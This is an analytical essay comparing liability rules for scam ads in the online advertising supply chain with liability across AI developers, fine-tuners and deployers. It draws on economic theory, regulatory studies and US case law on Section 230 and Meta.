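# Liability in the online advertising supply chain as a model for AI value chains

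## How an online ad is sold, how an AI product is built, and who can be made to pay

Online advertising is the sale of space on websites, apps and social networks to advertisers. Software does most of the selling. As a page loads, it chooses an ad for the person opening the page and sets the price, a method called programmatic advertising. Several companies may handle the ad and take a cut before anyone sees it. If the ad turns out to be a scam, each company can blame another, and the criminal who paid for it is hard to find.

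Artificial intelligence (AI) products also involve several firms. One trains a large general-purpose model, another may train it further for a particular task, and another offers the finished product to customers. Which of them should pay when the product does harm is a new legal question. The same question is much older for ads, and lawmakers have tried several answers, so the ad market offers evidence that does not yet exist for AI. Whether that evidence applies to AI depends on how similar the two supply chains are.

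### One ad through the open market

In an invented case, a criminal registers a company and pays for an ad in which a well-known television presenter seems to recommend an investment scheme. A retired teacher sees the ad beside an article on her local newspaper's website, clicks it, and sends the criminal her savings. The criminal is the advertiser (whoever pays for an ad), and the newspaper is the publisher (the site or app that shows it).

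The two never deal with each other. *Appendix M* to the digital advertising study by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2020) describes the process that connects them. When the teacher opens the page, her visit triggers requests to several selling platforms (SSPs), the software publishers use to offer their ad space. Each selling platform invites bids from many buying platforms (DSPs), the software that bids for advertisers. A buying platform already holds the criminal's campaign, including his budget, his target audience and the most he will pay. It checks the ad slot against every live campaign and sends back a bid. The selling platform rejects bids that break the newspaper's rules, ranks the rest by priority and price, and forwards the winner. The newspaper's ad server, the program that manages its ad space, then compares the offers with any deals the paper has made directly and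 picks an ad. The auction between the buying and selling platforms is called the ad exchange. Exchanges used to be separate businesses, but by 2020 selling platforms had largely absorbed them.

The buying platform has the most direct contact with a criminal who places an ad. It has his account, the ad and a description of the people he wants to reach, so it can demand proof of identity or turn him away. An advertiser may also come in through an ad network or a publisher's own sales tool, in which case that firm holds the account. *Online Advertising Programme Market Insights* (2022), a study by the consultancy Spark Ninety for the British government, found that most such firms did not publish what checks they made on new customers, and it was unclear whether they made any. Buying platforms generally review the ads, first with an automated scan and then, for some, with a human reviewer. A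 buying platform typically keeps between 5% and 20% of what the advertiser spends.

The selling platform knows the buying platform and sees the ad, but does not deal with the person behind it. Some selling platforms told the authority that they scan ads, and any of them could refuse one. Selling platforms keep 5% to 35% of the publisher's revenue. They charge higher rates in open auctions, where any advertiser may bid, than in invitation-only sales. Open auctions are also where publishers find it hardest to control the quality of the ads on their pages. The higher rate may only reflect higher costs, but it gives selling platforms little reason to steer publishers toward invitation-only sales.

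The newspaper knows its readers but sees the ad at about the moment they do. It can give its selling platforms a list of advertisers to block, but that is little use against a company the criminal registered last week. It could instead sell privately to advertisers it trusts, but someone has to set up each deal individually. According to *Appendix M*, these deals mostly suit large, well-known publishers; a small local paper is usually better off in the open auction. Based on the authority's fee ranges, the paper receives between 52 and 90 pence of each pound the criminal spends, before deducting smaller charges for data and ad serving. The teacher knows least of all, since she sees only a familiar face in a newspaper she trusts.

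Tracing an ad's route afterwards is harder than this account suggests. Newspapers commonly offer the same space through several selling platforms at once, and one buying platform may bid for it through more than one of them. The trade body IAB has introduced technical standards that let sellers see which buyers an intermediary represents, but how reliable a listed name is depends on how well the buyer's identity was checked. Firms in the chain already bargain over who bears a loss, but the loss they negotiate over is an unpaid bill. The newspaper group DMG Media told the authority that selling platforms were pressing for "sequential liability" clauses to protect themselves when a buying platform fails to pay them.

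The chain is also less fragmented than it looks in a diagram. The authority estimated, in a figure Spark Ninety repeats, that Google had 50% to 60% of the British market for buying platforms in 2019, and a similar share on the selling side. A US court found in 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) recounts that the government wanted Google to sell its exchange and its ad server for publishers. On September 2, 2026, the judge ordered changes to the system but refused a breakup, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Google will therefore continue to work for both sides in many auctions, where the excuse that nobody could see the whole chain is weak.

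### A closed platform does all of this itself

Meta, TikTok and Google's search business each sell ads, run the auction and own the pages where the ads appear. If the criminal had bought his ad from one of them, that one company would have held his account, reviewed the ad, chosen to show it to the teacher, received her complaint and kept all the money he paid.

Almost anyone with a registered business can buy ads through the platforms' self-service tools, and some platforms also let private individuals buy them. Spark Ninety contrasts this with British television, where an advertiser needs at least a few thousand pounds and a central body checks each ad before it airs. Closed platforms also review ads before they run, typically within about a day and largely by machine.

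Most online advertising money is spent on platforms where one firm handles the whole sale. The UK government's *Online Advertising Programme consultation* (2022) put Google and Facebook at around 80% of the British online ad market in 2019, and open-market sales at about 32% of spending on display ads, a category that excludes search. Fragmentation therefore cannot be the main reason that scam ads get through. When one firm can see the whole sale, the question is whether it has enough incentive to check for them.

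### Three harms that people confuse

In the teacher's case, a scam ad deceives the person who sees it, and that person loses money. In ad fraud, by contrast, someone cheats the advertiser, for example by sending robots to "view" ads or by passing off a worthless site as a famous one. Ad fraud happens mainly in the open market, because search engines and social networks give outsiders few ways to profit from fake visitors. An honest company's ad can also harm the public without deceiving anyone, by appearing on a page of disinformation and earning money for the page's owner. One respondent told the British government that fake news sites in Europe might be earning about $75 million a year from advertising.

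In a scam the advertiser is guilty and the publisher may be blameless, while in ad fraud it is usually the other way round. A check that guards against one can be useless against the other. When a buying platform screens websites for bots and suspicious behaviour, it protects advertisers, who are its paying customers. The teacher is not a customer of any company in this chain, and screening advertisers to protect her means turning away revenue.

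Most of the evidence on liability concerns scam ads. A cheated advertiser is a business with contracts and can argue for a refund, while disinformation has no single victim who can claim a specific sum.

### One AI product from developer to user

Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes systems that a firm builds in-house, systems that use another company's model over the internet, and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for a customer. An in-house system resembles the closed platform. The other arrangements look more like the open ad market, and a single product can combine them.

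Suppose a credit union puts a chat assistant on its website to answer members' questions about money. A foundation model developer trained the underlying model for general use. A software company, the fine-tuner, trained it further on transcripts from financial help desks. The credit union is the deployer, the firm that puts the product into use. A member asks whether she can close a savings account early without a penalty. The assistant wrongly says yes, and the penalty costs her several hundred pounds.

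The developer knows how it trained and tested the model. If it offers the model over the internet, it also processes every question and answer on its own machines. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) reports that such services were then sold on a pay-per-request basis, under standard contracts (at least for smaller clients), and typically with few or no checks on who the customer was or what it intended. Self-service advertising is sold in a similar way. The developer could refuse a customer or change the model for everyone. It could not easily spot this mistake, because it doesn't know the credit union's penalty rules. A developer that publishes its model for download has even less control, because the model runs on other people's machines.

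The fine-tuner, who earns a licence fee, knows what material it added and how the assistant performed in its own tests. It can correct errors about savings accounts in general, but may be unable to fix a flaw from the original training. The credit union knows its own rules, hears the complaints and can switch the assistant off, but it cannot see how the model arrives at an answer. Brown warns that small companies in the credit union's position may not have the power, access or capability to handle every risk, and that they need both information from their suppliers and a way to report problems back up the chain to whoever can fix them.

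Cobbe and colleagues use the phrase "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company understands little about the other firms in its supply chain, which may be only one or two steps away. Their examples are real products, such as university exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. The local newspaper may likewise know little about the criminal.

The scam was complete when the criminal uploaded it, and everyone after him passed it along unaltered, whereas the assistant's mistake could have entered at any stage or come from a combination of choices that were each reasonable. Also, nobody in the credit union's chain meant any harm, so the law has no obvious wrongdoer to start with.

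### Who can be made to pay

A liability placement is a choice of which actor in a chain must pay for a harm, and under what conditions. The main ones are these:

- Under wrongdoer-only liability, the person who committed the wrong owes the victim, and nobody else in the chain does.
- Under notice-based liability, an intermediary pays only if it learned of the harmful item and then failed to act.
- Under fault liability, an intermediary pays if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping an identity check that a careful firm would have made.
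- Under strict liability, an intermediary pays for a defined kind of harm however careful it was.
- Under a fixed split, the law sets each party's share in advance, such as half from the bank that sent the victim's money and half from the bank that received it.
- Under payment with recourse, one party that the victim can easily find pays her at once, and may then recover the money from another party in the chain.

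Real laws combine these ways of placing liability. A hosting exemption, for example, frees an intermediary from liability for what other people post or advertise. In some countries the exemption is unconditional, and in others it lasts only until someone notifies the intermediary of the content. The economic case for each placement depends largely on who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

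Advertising has long relied on something close to wrongdoer-only liability. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, an industry body, holds advertisers primarily responsible for most online ads and gives publishers, agencies and others a secondary responsibility. This works tolerably against a company that exaggerates what its shampoo can do, but not against a criminal. The consumer site MoneySavingExpert argued in its *MSE response to Online Advertising Programme consultation* (2022) that the authority was extremely unlikely to find anyone to hold to account, and that the police largely lacked the capacity to investigate. If the wrongdoer has vanished and nobody else is liable, the teacher bears the loss. Recourse has the same weakness, since a bank or platform that has refunded her still needs someone solvent to pursue.

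A duty that a regulator enforces differs from liability in that any fine goes to the state. The fine may make a platform more careful, but it doesn't compensate the victim. Such duties can also cover only part of the supply chain. The fraudulent-advertising duty in Britain's Online Safety Bill, as the government described it in 2022, covered platforms but not buying platforms, selling platforms or publishers. In July 2023 the UK government announced plans for new statutory rules that would also cover intermediaries and publishers.

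### What a falling fraud figure can mean

Supporters of a liability rule often cite a drop in reported fraud after it took effect. The rule may have prevented fraud by making firms check more carefully. It may also have displaced fraud to another country, channel or kind of victim.

Scammers have many places to advertise. Spark Ninety describes an "alternative" supply chain, with many of its intermediaries based abroad, that serves adult sites and others that mainstream ad companies avoid. One firm in this chain claimed to handle 218 million ad views a day in the UK. The same scam can also run in several places at once, so a count from one platform would miss most of its traffic. Between June 2020 and September 2021, online platforms and ad networks removed 765 ads or accounts after alerts from the Advertising Standards Authority, and in 630 of those cases the alert concerned an ad seen on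 a different platform.

The figure can change because reporting changes, even when the amount of fraud does not. If a new rule makes banks refund victims who report fraud, more victims will report it, and a successful rule can look like a failure in its first year. The categories are also unreliable. A police analysis attributed 35,115 British fraud reports in 2020/21, with losses of about £400 million, to online ads by searching victims' accounts for words such as "ad" or "banner". This method misses victims who never mentioned the ad and includes some frauds that began with an ordinary post or search result. Complaints to the Advertising Standards Authority are a worse guide because its case figures generally exclude scams. Complaint cases about open-market display ads fell 31% in 2021, but that is almost no evidence about the teacher's problem.

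Rates can also mislead. If scam ads fall from 0.16% to 0.12% of all ads while the number of ads grows by half, people see about an eighth more scams. A convincing study therefore needs a comparison group unaffected by the rule, figures for neighbouring channels where criminals might have moved, and a measure of fraud that doesn't depend on victims reporting it.

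## What economic theory predicts about where liability should fall

Economists who study accident law add what people spend on preventing harm to the cost of the harm that still happens. The best level of care makes that sum as small as possible. Beyond that level, an extra pound spent on prevention saves less than a pound of harm, so by this standard some scams are too expensive to stop. The same sum can be used to compare liability placements if one can predict how firms will behave under each, and most of the theory is about that prediction.

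### The party best placed to prevent the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on the "least-cost avoider", meaning whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, contrasted this with the usual test of fault, from the American judge Learned Hand. Under Hand's test, a party is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A court has to make that comparison after the event, usually knowing less than the parties did. Hirschoff and Calabresi wanted courts to decide the easier question of which party was in the better position to make the comparison and act on it. That party then pays for the loss whether or not it was careless, and decides which precautions are worth buying.

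The buying platform fits best among the firms that handled the ad the teacher saw, because it holds the criminal's account. The teacher's bank is harder to place. It knows nothing about the ad, but it can compare the payment with her usual ones and block it even after every firm in the ad chain has failed to stop the ad.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives that the two main liability rules create, leaving aside legal costs and attitudes to risk. Under fault liability, a careful driver pays for no accidents, so he ignores the risk to pedestrians when he decides how far to drive. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident he causes, so he drives carefully and also drives less. An ad platform faces a similar choice when it decides how many ads to accept and of what kind. Under fault liability, a platform that made every check a court could ask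 for would have no reason to stay out of a category such as high-return investments, even though some scams there get past careful checks.

Whether the victim is a customer also matters. Shavell reasoned that if diners know how likely each restaurant is to poison them, dirty restaurants lose business and there is little need for liability. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen cannot charge more for it, so no restaurant has a reason to clean. The credit union's member is like the diner who knows only the average risk, because she cannot tell a reliable chat assistant from an unreliable one. The teacher is in a worse position because she is nobody's customer, so she pays no price that could reflect the risk.

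Shavell proved that when both sides can affect the risk, no liability rule based on their care and the harm done will lead both to the right level of care and the right amount of activity. Each would have to bear the whole loss, but a liability rule can only divide the loss between them.

### When the party at fault cannot pay

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court orders "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. He will therefore take too little care, and may take up dangerous activities that he would avoid if he had to pay the full amount.

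Suppose a small firm may cause a loss of $100,000, with a chance of 10% if it is careless and 2% if it spends $5,000 on care. Care is worthwhile because it prevents $8,000 of expected harm. If the firm owns only $60,000, however, care reduces its expected payment under strict liability by 8% of $60,000, or $4,800, so it takes no care. Under fault liability, a careful firm owes nothing, so care removes the whole 10% risk of losing $60,000. That is worth $6,000, so the firm takes care. Shavell proved more generally that fault liability still induces enough care at some levels of wealth where strict liability does not. With $30,000, the firm is careless under both rules. A criminal who has vanished with the money is a more extreme case of the same problem.

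Each of the remedies Shavell considered has drawbacks. Compulsory insurance leads to proper care if insurers can see how careful their customers are and price cover accordingly. If they cannot, it can reduce care. A power company with $200 million of its own at stake may pay for extra safety inspections, while the same company with a $1 billion policy may not. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, added that such requirements also shut out some parties with few assets. A large deposit from every advertiser would deter some criminals, but also honest small sellers, such as someone who sells candles from her kitchen.

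Another remedy is to extend liability to someone connected with the injurer. This works to the degree that the new party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Platforms and banks easily have the assets, and a buying platform that can close the criminal's account also has the control. In the credit union's chain, the fine-tuner may be a small software company that could not pay for a widespread error. The developer can pay, but has only partial control over what the assistant tells members. Making only the small firm liable also gives larger firms a reason to leave the riskiest work to it.

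### Why firms that share one outcome each do too little

When a scam gets through or a chat assistant gives a wrong answer, several firms have contributed to the result. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 what happens when people produce something together and nobody can see who contributed what. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's article, fills in the details of the proof.

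Each member of a team chooses how much effort to make, and the members divide the whole result among themselves. The best outcome requires each member to keep working until another pound's worth of effort adds only a pound to the result. A member will do that only if he receives the whole of every extra pound he produces, which means his marginal share must equal 1. But because the members divide exactly what they produce, their marginal shares must add up to 1, so in a team of two or more they cannot each equal 1.

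That proof covers only smooth sharing rules, but the full proof also covers bonuses and sudden drops in pay. Since nobody knows who slacked, a fall in output must reduce every member's pay by enough to deter each of them from slacking. In a team of two, their combined pay would have to fall by about two pounds for every pound of missing output, but there is only one pound less to share.

The solution is to let some of the money leave the team. Everyone gets a bonus if the result reaches the target and nothing if it falls short, in which case some of the output goes to no one in the team. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that shareholders can collect what the workers forgo. In liability, the state can play this role by fining each firm for the full loss instead of dividing one loss among them. However, Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*,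 found that this remedy does not generally work when members dislike risk, and considered a "massacre" contract, which no court would adopt, that punishes all but one of them after a bad result.

Better measurement is another possible solution. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, members can divide the whole result and still all work properly if the number of separate choices they make, divided by one less than the number of members, is smaller than the number of separate outcomes an observer can measure. With one choice each, two firms would need three measures, and three firms, such as a developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer, would need two. The condition is abstract, but it suggests that a regulator who records only the victim's total loss discards useful information.

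### A bank, a platform and one scam campaign

Suppose a scam campaign will cause a loss of 100 if nobody intervenes. Careful checks by the victims' bank cost 10 and cut the loss to 60. Careful checks by the platform cost 20 and cut it to 30. If both check carefully, the loss is 15. In the table, each firm's bill includes the cost of its own checks.

| Who takes care | Loss that remains | Total cost | Loss split 50/50: bank's bill, platform's bill | Careless party pays: bank's bill, platform's bill |
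|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Bank only | 60 | 70 | 40, 30 | 10, 60 |
| Platform only | 30 | 50 | 15, 35 | 30, 20 |
| Both | 15 | 45 | 17.5, 27.5 | 10, 20 |

If either the platform or the bank can act, but not both, the platform is the least-cost avoider. Its checks cost twice as much as the bank's, but the total cost is 50 when the platform takes care and 70 when the bank does.

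Britain splits the loss from some payment fraud evenly between the sending and receiving banks. If the platform and the bank split the loss this way, the platform takes care whatever the bank does, because care lowers its bill either way. The bank then does nothing, because its bill would be 17.5 with care and 15 without. Its care would reduce the loss by 15 at a cost of 10, but the bank would receive only half of that saving. The total is therefore 50, rather than the 45 it would be if both took care.

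No other division of the loss does better. Even if the platform is careful, the bank must bear at least 67% of the loss for its checks to be worth their cost. The platform must bear at least 44% for its own care to be worthwhile when the bank is careful, so the two shares add up to 111% of the loss. Holmström's theorem covers effort that people can vary by degrees, where sharing the loss always leads to too little effort. Sharing can sometimes work with yes-or-no choices like these, but it doesn't in this case.

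The platform also gets paid for the ads, as Meta does when scams run on its sites. Suppose it earns 25 from the campaign if the full loss occurs, and proportionately less if the loss is smaller. This income comes out of the criminal's takings, so it doesn't change the total cost to society. Under the even split, the platform's net cost is now 25 if neither firm takes care and 27.5 if it alone does. If the bank takes care, the platform's net cost is 15 without checks of its own and 23.75 with them. The platform therefore does nothing whether or not the bank takes care, so the bank acts alone and the total cost rises to 70. Revenue equal to a quarter of the loss is enough to shift care from the firm that is better at it to the one that is worse.

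Under the last rule in the table, a firm that alone fails to take due care pays the whole loss, and the two firms split it if both fail. Each firm then does better by taking care, whatever the other does. This holds even after counting the platform's ad income, because a careless platform facing a careful bank would pay 60 to keep 15. The total is 45. However, when both firms are careful, the victims bear the remaining loss of 15. Splitting that loss between the firms would fix this and preserve the incentive to take care, since the bank would still face 17.5 with care and 30 without.

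Strict liability for the platform alone produces a total of 50, with or without the ad income. The platform might then improve on that by contracting to pay the bank 10 for checks that reduce the loss by 15. If every firm can pay its debts and contracts cost little to write and enforce, firms can bargain to move from a mediocre placement of liability to a good one. Those are strong assumptions for a bank and a platform with millions of customers and no dealings with each other.

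### Models of platform liability

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) models a platform that connects users with firms, some safe and some harmful. The platform sets a price for each interaction and decides how much to spend on auditing firms to find and block the harmful ones. If the firms can and must pay for all the harm they cause, platform liability is unnecessary. If they cannot pay in full, making the platform pay the rest gives it a reason to raise its price and audit more.

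Whether full platform liability is best depends partly on which firms leave when the platform raises its prices. Higher prices drive out harmful firms first if those firms gain less from each interaction than safe ones do. If safe firms gain less, they leave first, and the best level of liability is less than full. The scam-ad market looks more like the second case, because a criminal keeps nearly everything his victims send him and can outbid an honest advertiser with thin margins. If so, most of the benefit of liability has to come from auditing, and a platform that only raised its prices would make matters worse.

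According to Hua and Spier, the answer also depends on whether users must consent to an interaction, how far users take the harm into account themselves, and whether others can observe the platform's effort. Their earlier paper, *Platform Liability Rules* (2023), covers platforms that earn part of their revenue from advertising or data sales, where more users mean more revenue and more harm. Strict liability and fault liability both lead such a platform to take efficient care. Any difference between the two rules must therefore come from other choices, such as how large the platform grows, which is comparable to how much a driver drives.

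*Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2025) studies a marketplace where innovators compete with imitators who infringe their intellectual property. Holding the platform liable for the copies can raise or lower the commission it charges, depending on how screening affects the volume of trade. It can also encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how strongly innovators attract buyers to the platform. In the paper's analysis, when liability discourages innovation, the platform, the buyers, the innovators and even the imitators all end up worse off. This is a reason not to assume that more liability is always better, but it applies only partly to scams, because a buyer may be happy with a cheap copy but nobody is happy with a fake investment scheme. As in the marketplace for copies, honest sellers may still face higher fees or leave.

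Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argued that economics no longer justifies a broad shield from liability for platforms, because platforms can profit from bad actors and can now monitor them automatically. The models above support that conclusion but are much less useful for choosing among the alternatives to a shield.

### Models of AI supply chains

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the relationship between a foundation model developer and the firms that adapt its model. They first bargain over how to split the revenue. The developer then improves the model to some level, and each adapting firm decides whether to improve it further. Some firms contribute, some sell the model unchanged and free-ride on the developer's work, and some stay out. Even a developer that can dictate terms may give up part of the revenue, because an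 adapting firm would otherwise have no reason to improve the model.

That game was about performance. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), the firms also choose a level of safety, and a regulator can set a minimum level for either firm or both. The paper's simplest case has one developer and one fine-tuner, and safety is the only quality that matters. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue, and raising safety costs a firm the square of the increase.

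With an even revenue split and no regulation, each firm raises safety by 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875. A single firm running both stages would raise safety to 1. The shortfall comes from the shared-outcome problem, in which each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives half the benefit.

Now the regulator requires only the fine-tuner to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49. The developer stops investing because the fine-tuner has to make up the difference, which leaves the fine-tuner almost no profit (about 0.005) and raises the developer's profit to 0.245. Safety is 0.49, slightly lower than with no rule. With a weaker floor of 0.38, the developer still prefers to invest nothing, and safety falls to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues proved that for every revenue split in which both firms get something, some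 floor on the fine-tuner alone reduces safety. They also found that the range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger.

Floors on both firms reverse the result. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the fine-tuner must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Both firms would have liked to promise each other this much effort without floors, but the promise would not have been credible, because the fine-tuner moves last and would have gained by cutting back once the developer had done its part. The researchers also solved 49,686 versions of a game that included performance as well as safety. The floors that backfired were again weak ones, set just below the unregulated level of safety and applied mostly to the fine-tuner.

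The backfiring result cannot occur if the floor is at or above the level of safety the firms would have chosen without it, so it is an argument against weak standards for one firm, not against regulating fine-tuners or deployers in general. The model assumes that buyers pay more for safety, that everyone can measure safety on a single scale, and that firms always obey the floor or leave the market. It leaves out victims and damages. Still, a due-care duty that applied only to the credit union would work in much the same way, because the credit union would have to bring the assistant up to standard no matter how poor the model it bought was.

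### Where the predictions are weakest

The rule that did best in the numerical example requires the most from courts. *Liability for accidents* (2008), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, points out that courts using such rules must work out the best level of care for at least one party, which generally means knowing how the risk changes with each party's precautions. In the example a judge would need all four loss figures, whereas under strict liability a court needs to know only the loss and who must pay it. Suppose the judge mistakenly requires the platform to make checks costing 30 that achieve no more than the ordinary ones costing 20. The platform will comply, because falling short would cost it 35, and the total becomes 55, worse than under the crude even split.

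Courts can also miss carelessness altogether, because many victims never sue and those who do may be unable to prove what a platform failed to check. When the bank in the example is careful, the platform takes care only if it expects to be caught more than about 52% of the time. Without the ad income, that threshold would be a third.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), argues that a further measurement is useful for judging what someone did only if it adds information about their actions. A break-in, for example, suggests that a householder may have been lax about locks. If precautions don't affect how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss adds no information, so the householder should pay a fixed amount and the insurer the rest. By the same reasoning, the number of scam ads a platform let through is better evidence of how well it checks ads than the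 amount one victim lost. A penalty per ad may therefore be a better incentive than liability for a share of each loss, although it does not compensate victims. It also requires a count of scam ads, and platforms reporting their own would have reason to choose numbers that favour them. Holmström saw a similar incentive in his first job, collecting data from factories for a company planning model, when managers wanted to know which numbers would get their plant the most money.

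All these calculations also ignore displacement. A platform's checks can reduce its own liability without reducing the public's losses if the fraud moves elsewhere. In the example, the platform's care alone costs 20 and cuts the loss by 70. If more than 50 of that 70 reappears elsewhere, the checks cost society more than they save, but a platform that is liable only for its own ads will still make them. Applying the same rule to every platform leaves criminals fewer places to go, but it won't easily reach the overseas intermediaries of the "alternative" supply chain. This is an argument for involving banks, whose checks apply wherever the victim saw the ad, although criminals can respond by asking for another form of payment. Theory cannot predict what share of the losses will move, and that share could change which firm is the least-cost avoider.

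The last weakness is that liability can lead platforms to turn away honest advertisers. Suppose an honest ad is worth 5 in total to the advertiser, its customers and the platform, including the platform's fee of 1, while a scam ad does harm of 100. Under strict liability, the platform rejects any ad with more than a 1% chance of being a scam, because its fee no longer covers the risk. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the ad would be worth running up to a chance of nearly 5%. Among ads with a 3% chance, the platform would turn away 97 honest advertisers to stop three criminals. It could instead charge riskier advertisers more, if they would pay. Fault liability eases the problem because a platform that made the required checks would not be liable, but it also removes the platform's incentive to prevent scams that those checks miss. A foundation model developer that collects a small fee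 per request, and had to pay several hundred pounds for each wrong answer about a savings account, would have the same reason to stop serving credit unions.

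## What courts and regulators have decided about harmful ads

In scam ad cases, judges ask whose statement the ad was, who knew it was false, and who had promised to do something about it. They rarely ask who could have stopped the scam at the lowest cost. These questions point first to the advertiser, who has usually disappeared by then, so victims have tried to hold the companies that carried the ad liable. In most of the recent cases, that company is Meta.

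Courts have said a great deal about closed platforms and very little about exchanges, buying platforms and selling platforms. One practical reason is that a Facebook user knows where she saw an ad and has a contract with the company that showed it. The teacher who saw an ad beside a newspaper article would first have to find out which buying platform had placed it.

### Networks that recruit other people to advertise

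Some advertisers pay affiliates a commission for each customer they bring in through their own ads. An affiliate network recruits the affiliates and passes on their commissions. The leading American decision on such a network is *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, won the case in a federal appeals court in New York. LeadClick's client sold weight-loss and colon-cleansing products, and some affiliates promoted them through fake news sites with invented reporters and reader comments. LeadClick had not written the sites, but its employees knew about them, bought advertising space for them and sometimes told affiliates what to change.

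The court held that a company breaks the federal ban on deceptive practices if it knows of a deception and either takes part in it or has the authority to control it. LeadClick had to give up $11.9 million. Control was also one of Shavell's conditions for making someone else pay for an injurer who can't. The knowledge requirement is less helpful, because it gives a network a reason not to look closely at its affiliates. The money would also be harder to recover today, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the provision the FTC had long used to obtain such payments does not authorise them.

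### Newspapers, websites and Section 230

Judge Ryan Nelson (2024), in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, traced how American law came to treat websites differently from newspapers. A newspaper that printed someone else's unlawful ad was usually liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the ad was unlawful. In 1995, a New York court held the online service Prodigy to a stricter standard because it had removed some offensive messages. This made it safer for a service to check nothing than to check some messages, and Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

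Judge Nelson believes that Congress meant only to bring the newspaper rule online. Other judges, starting with an appeals court in 1997, held that the immunity covers even a company that knows the material is illegal. An American newspaper could therefore be liable for a scam ad in its printed edition but immune for the same ad on its website. These judges thought that broad immunity would encourage companies to police themselves. Nelson followed the precedents but urged his colleagues to reconsider them because, he argued, a company that earns money from unlawful ads has an incentive for "willful blindness".

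Section 230 protects a company only when a claim treats it as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. To overcome that protection, a plaintiff must show either that the company owed some other duty, such as one created by a promise, or that it helped create the ad.

### Whether targeting makes a platform a co-author

In 2021, Christopher Calise and Anastasia Groschen sued Meta after responding to ads on Facebook. Calise had paid about $49 for a car-engine kit that never arrived, and Groschen had bought a toy for her toddler and received something quite different. They alleged that Meta sought advertisers in China while knowing that nearly 30% of the ads placed from there broke at least one of its policies.

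The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected their claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition in 2024. The judges asked where each alleged duty came from and what Meta would have to do to meet it. All three claims would have required Meta to vet other people's ads, which is a publisher's job. The judges also found that Meta had not helped to create the ads by soliciting and assisting advertisers, because honest advertisers received the same help. They contrasted this with a flatmate-finding site that had lost its immunity because it made users choose from prepared answers about sex and children, and those answers were themselves the alleged discrimination.

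Scammers used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida investment adviser, along with invented quotations, in ads for a Chinese healthcare stock that later lost about 90% of its value in minutes. Suddeth and other advisers argued that Meta's software had helped to develop the ads by choosing who would see them and spreading them widely. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), because the scammers alone had decided to impersonate Suddeth and the targeting tools worked the same way for everyone.

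He also ruled out some alternatives. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but in the Ninth Circuit it covers only established federal rights such as copyright and trademark, so the advisers couldn't use it for their state-law rights over their names and faces. A claim that Meta should have warned people would need proof that Meta knew of a conspiracy operating independently of its publishing.

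The advisers then dropped the claims about the ads from their complaint and now say that the impersonation took place in WhatsApp groups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit*). Meta called this concession "fatal" and in May asked the judge to end the case for good.

A court in Baltimore reached the same result in June 2026. According to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, the owners of an estate agency alleged that fraudsters broke into vacant homes, changed the locks and advertised the homes on Facebook Marketplace and Instagram. The agency's owners argued that Meta could have checked ownership against public land records. The case ended under Section 230 before anyone compared the cost of that check with the harm it might prevent.

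These rulings protect ad selection, which is probably the part of the service that matters most to a scammer. The Calise plaintiffs quoted scammers who said that access to Meta's users had "revolutionized" their trade. But nearly every ad-funded site selects ads for its visitors, so treating selection as authorship would leave very little immunity for advertising.

### What a platform promised its users

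The Ninth Circuit did let Calise and Groschen pursue their claim that Meta broke its promises. It relied on an earlier case in which Yahoo promised a woman that it would remove fake profiles posted by her former boyfriend but did not. Removing profiles is a publisher's job, but Yahoo's duty to remove these came from its promise. Facebook's terms said the company would "take appropriate action" if it learned of harmful conduct, and its Community Standards said it removed content that defrauds people. The judges left open whether those statements were enforceable promises.

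Judge Jeffrey White decided in September 2025 that they were. He also refused to apply Meta's disclaimer of liability, calling it unconscionable. Meta is appealing. MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads* reports the company's arguments that the Community Standards bind users but not Meta, that the terms describe aspirations, and that a limit on liability is reasonable for a free service.

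Several consumer groups replied in Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that an ordinary reader would take "we will take appropriate action", followed by a list of examples, to mean that Meta had to do something. They argued that the disclaimer covers what other people post, so Meta remains responsible for its own promise.

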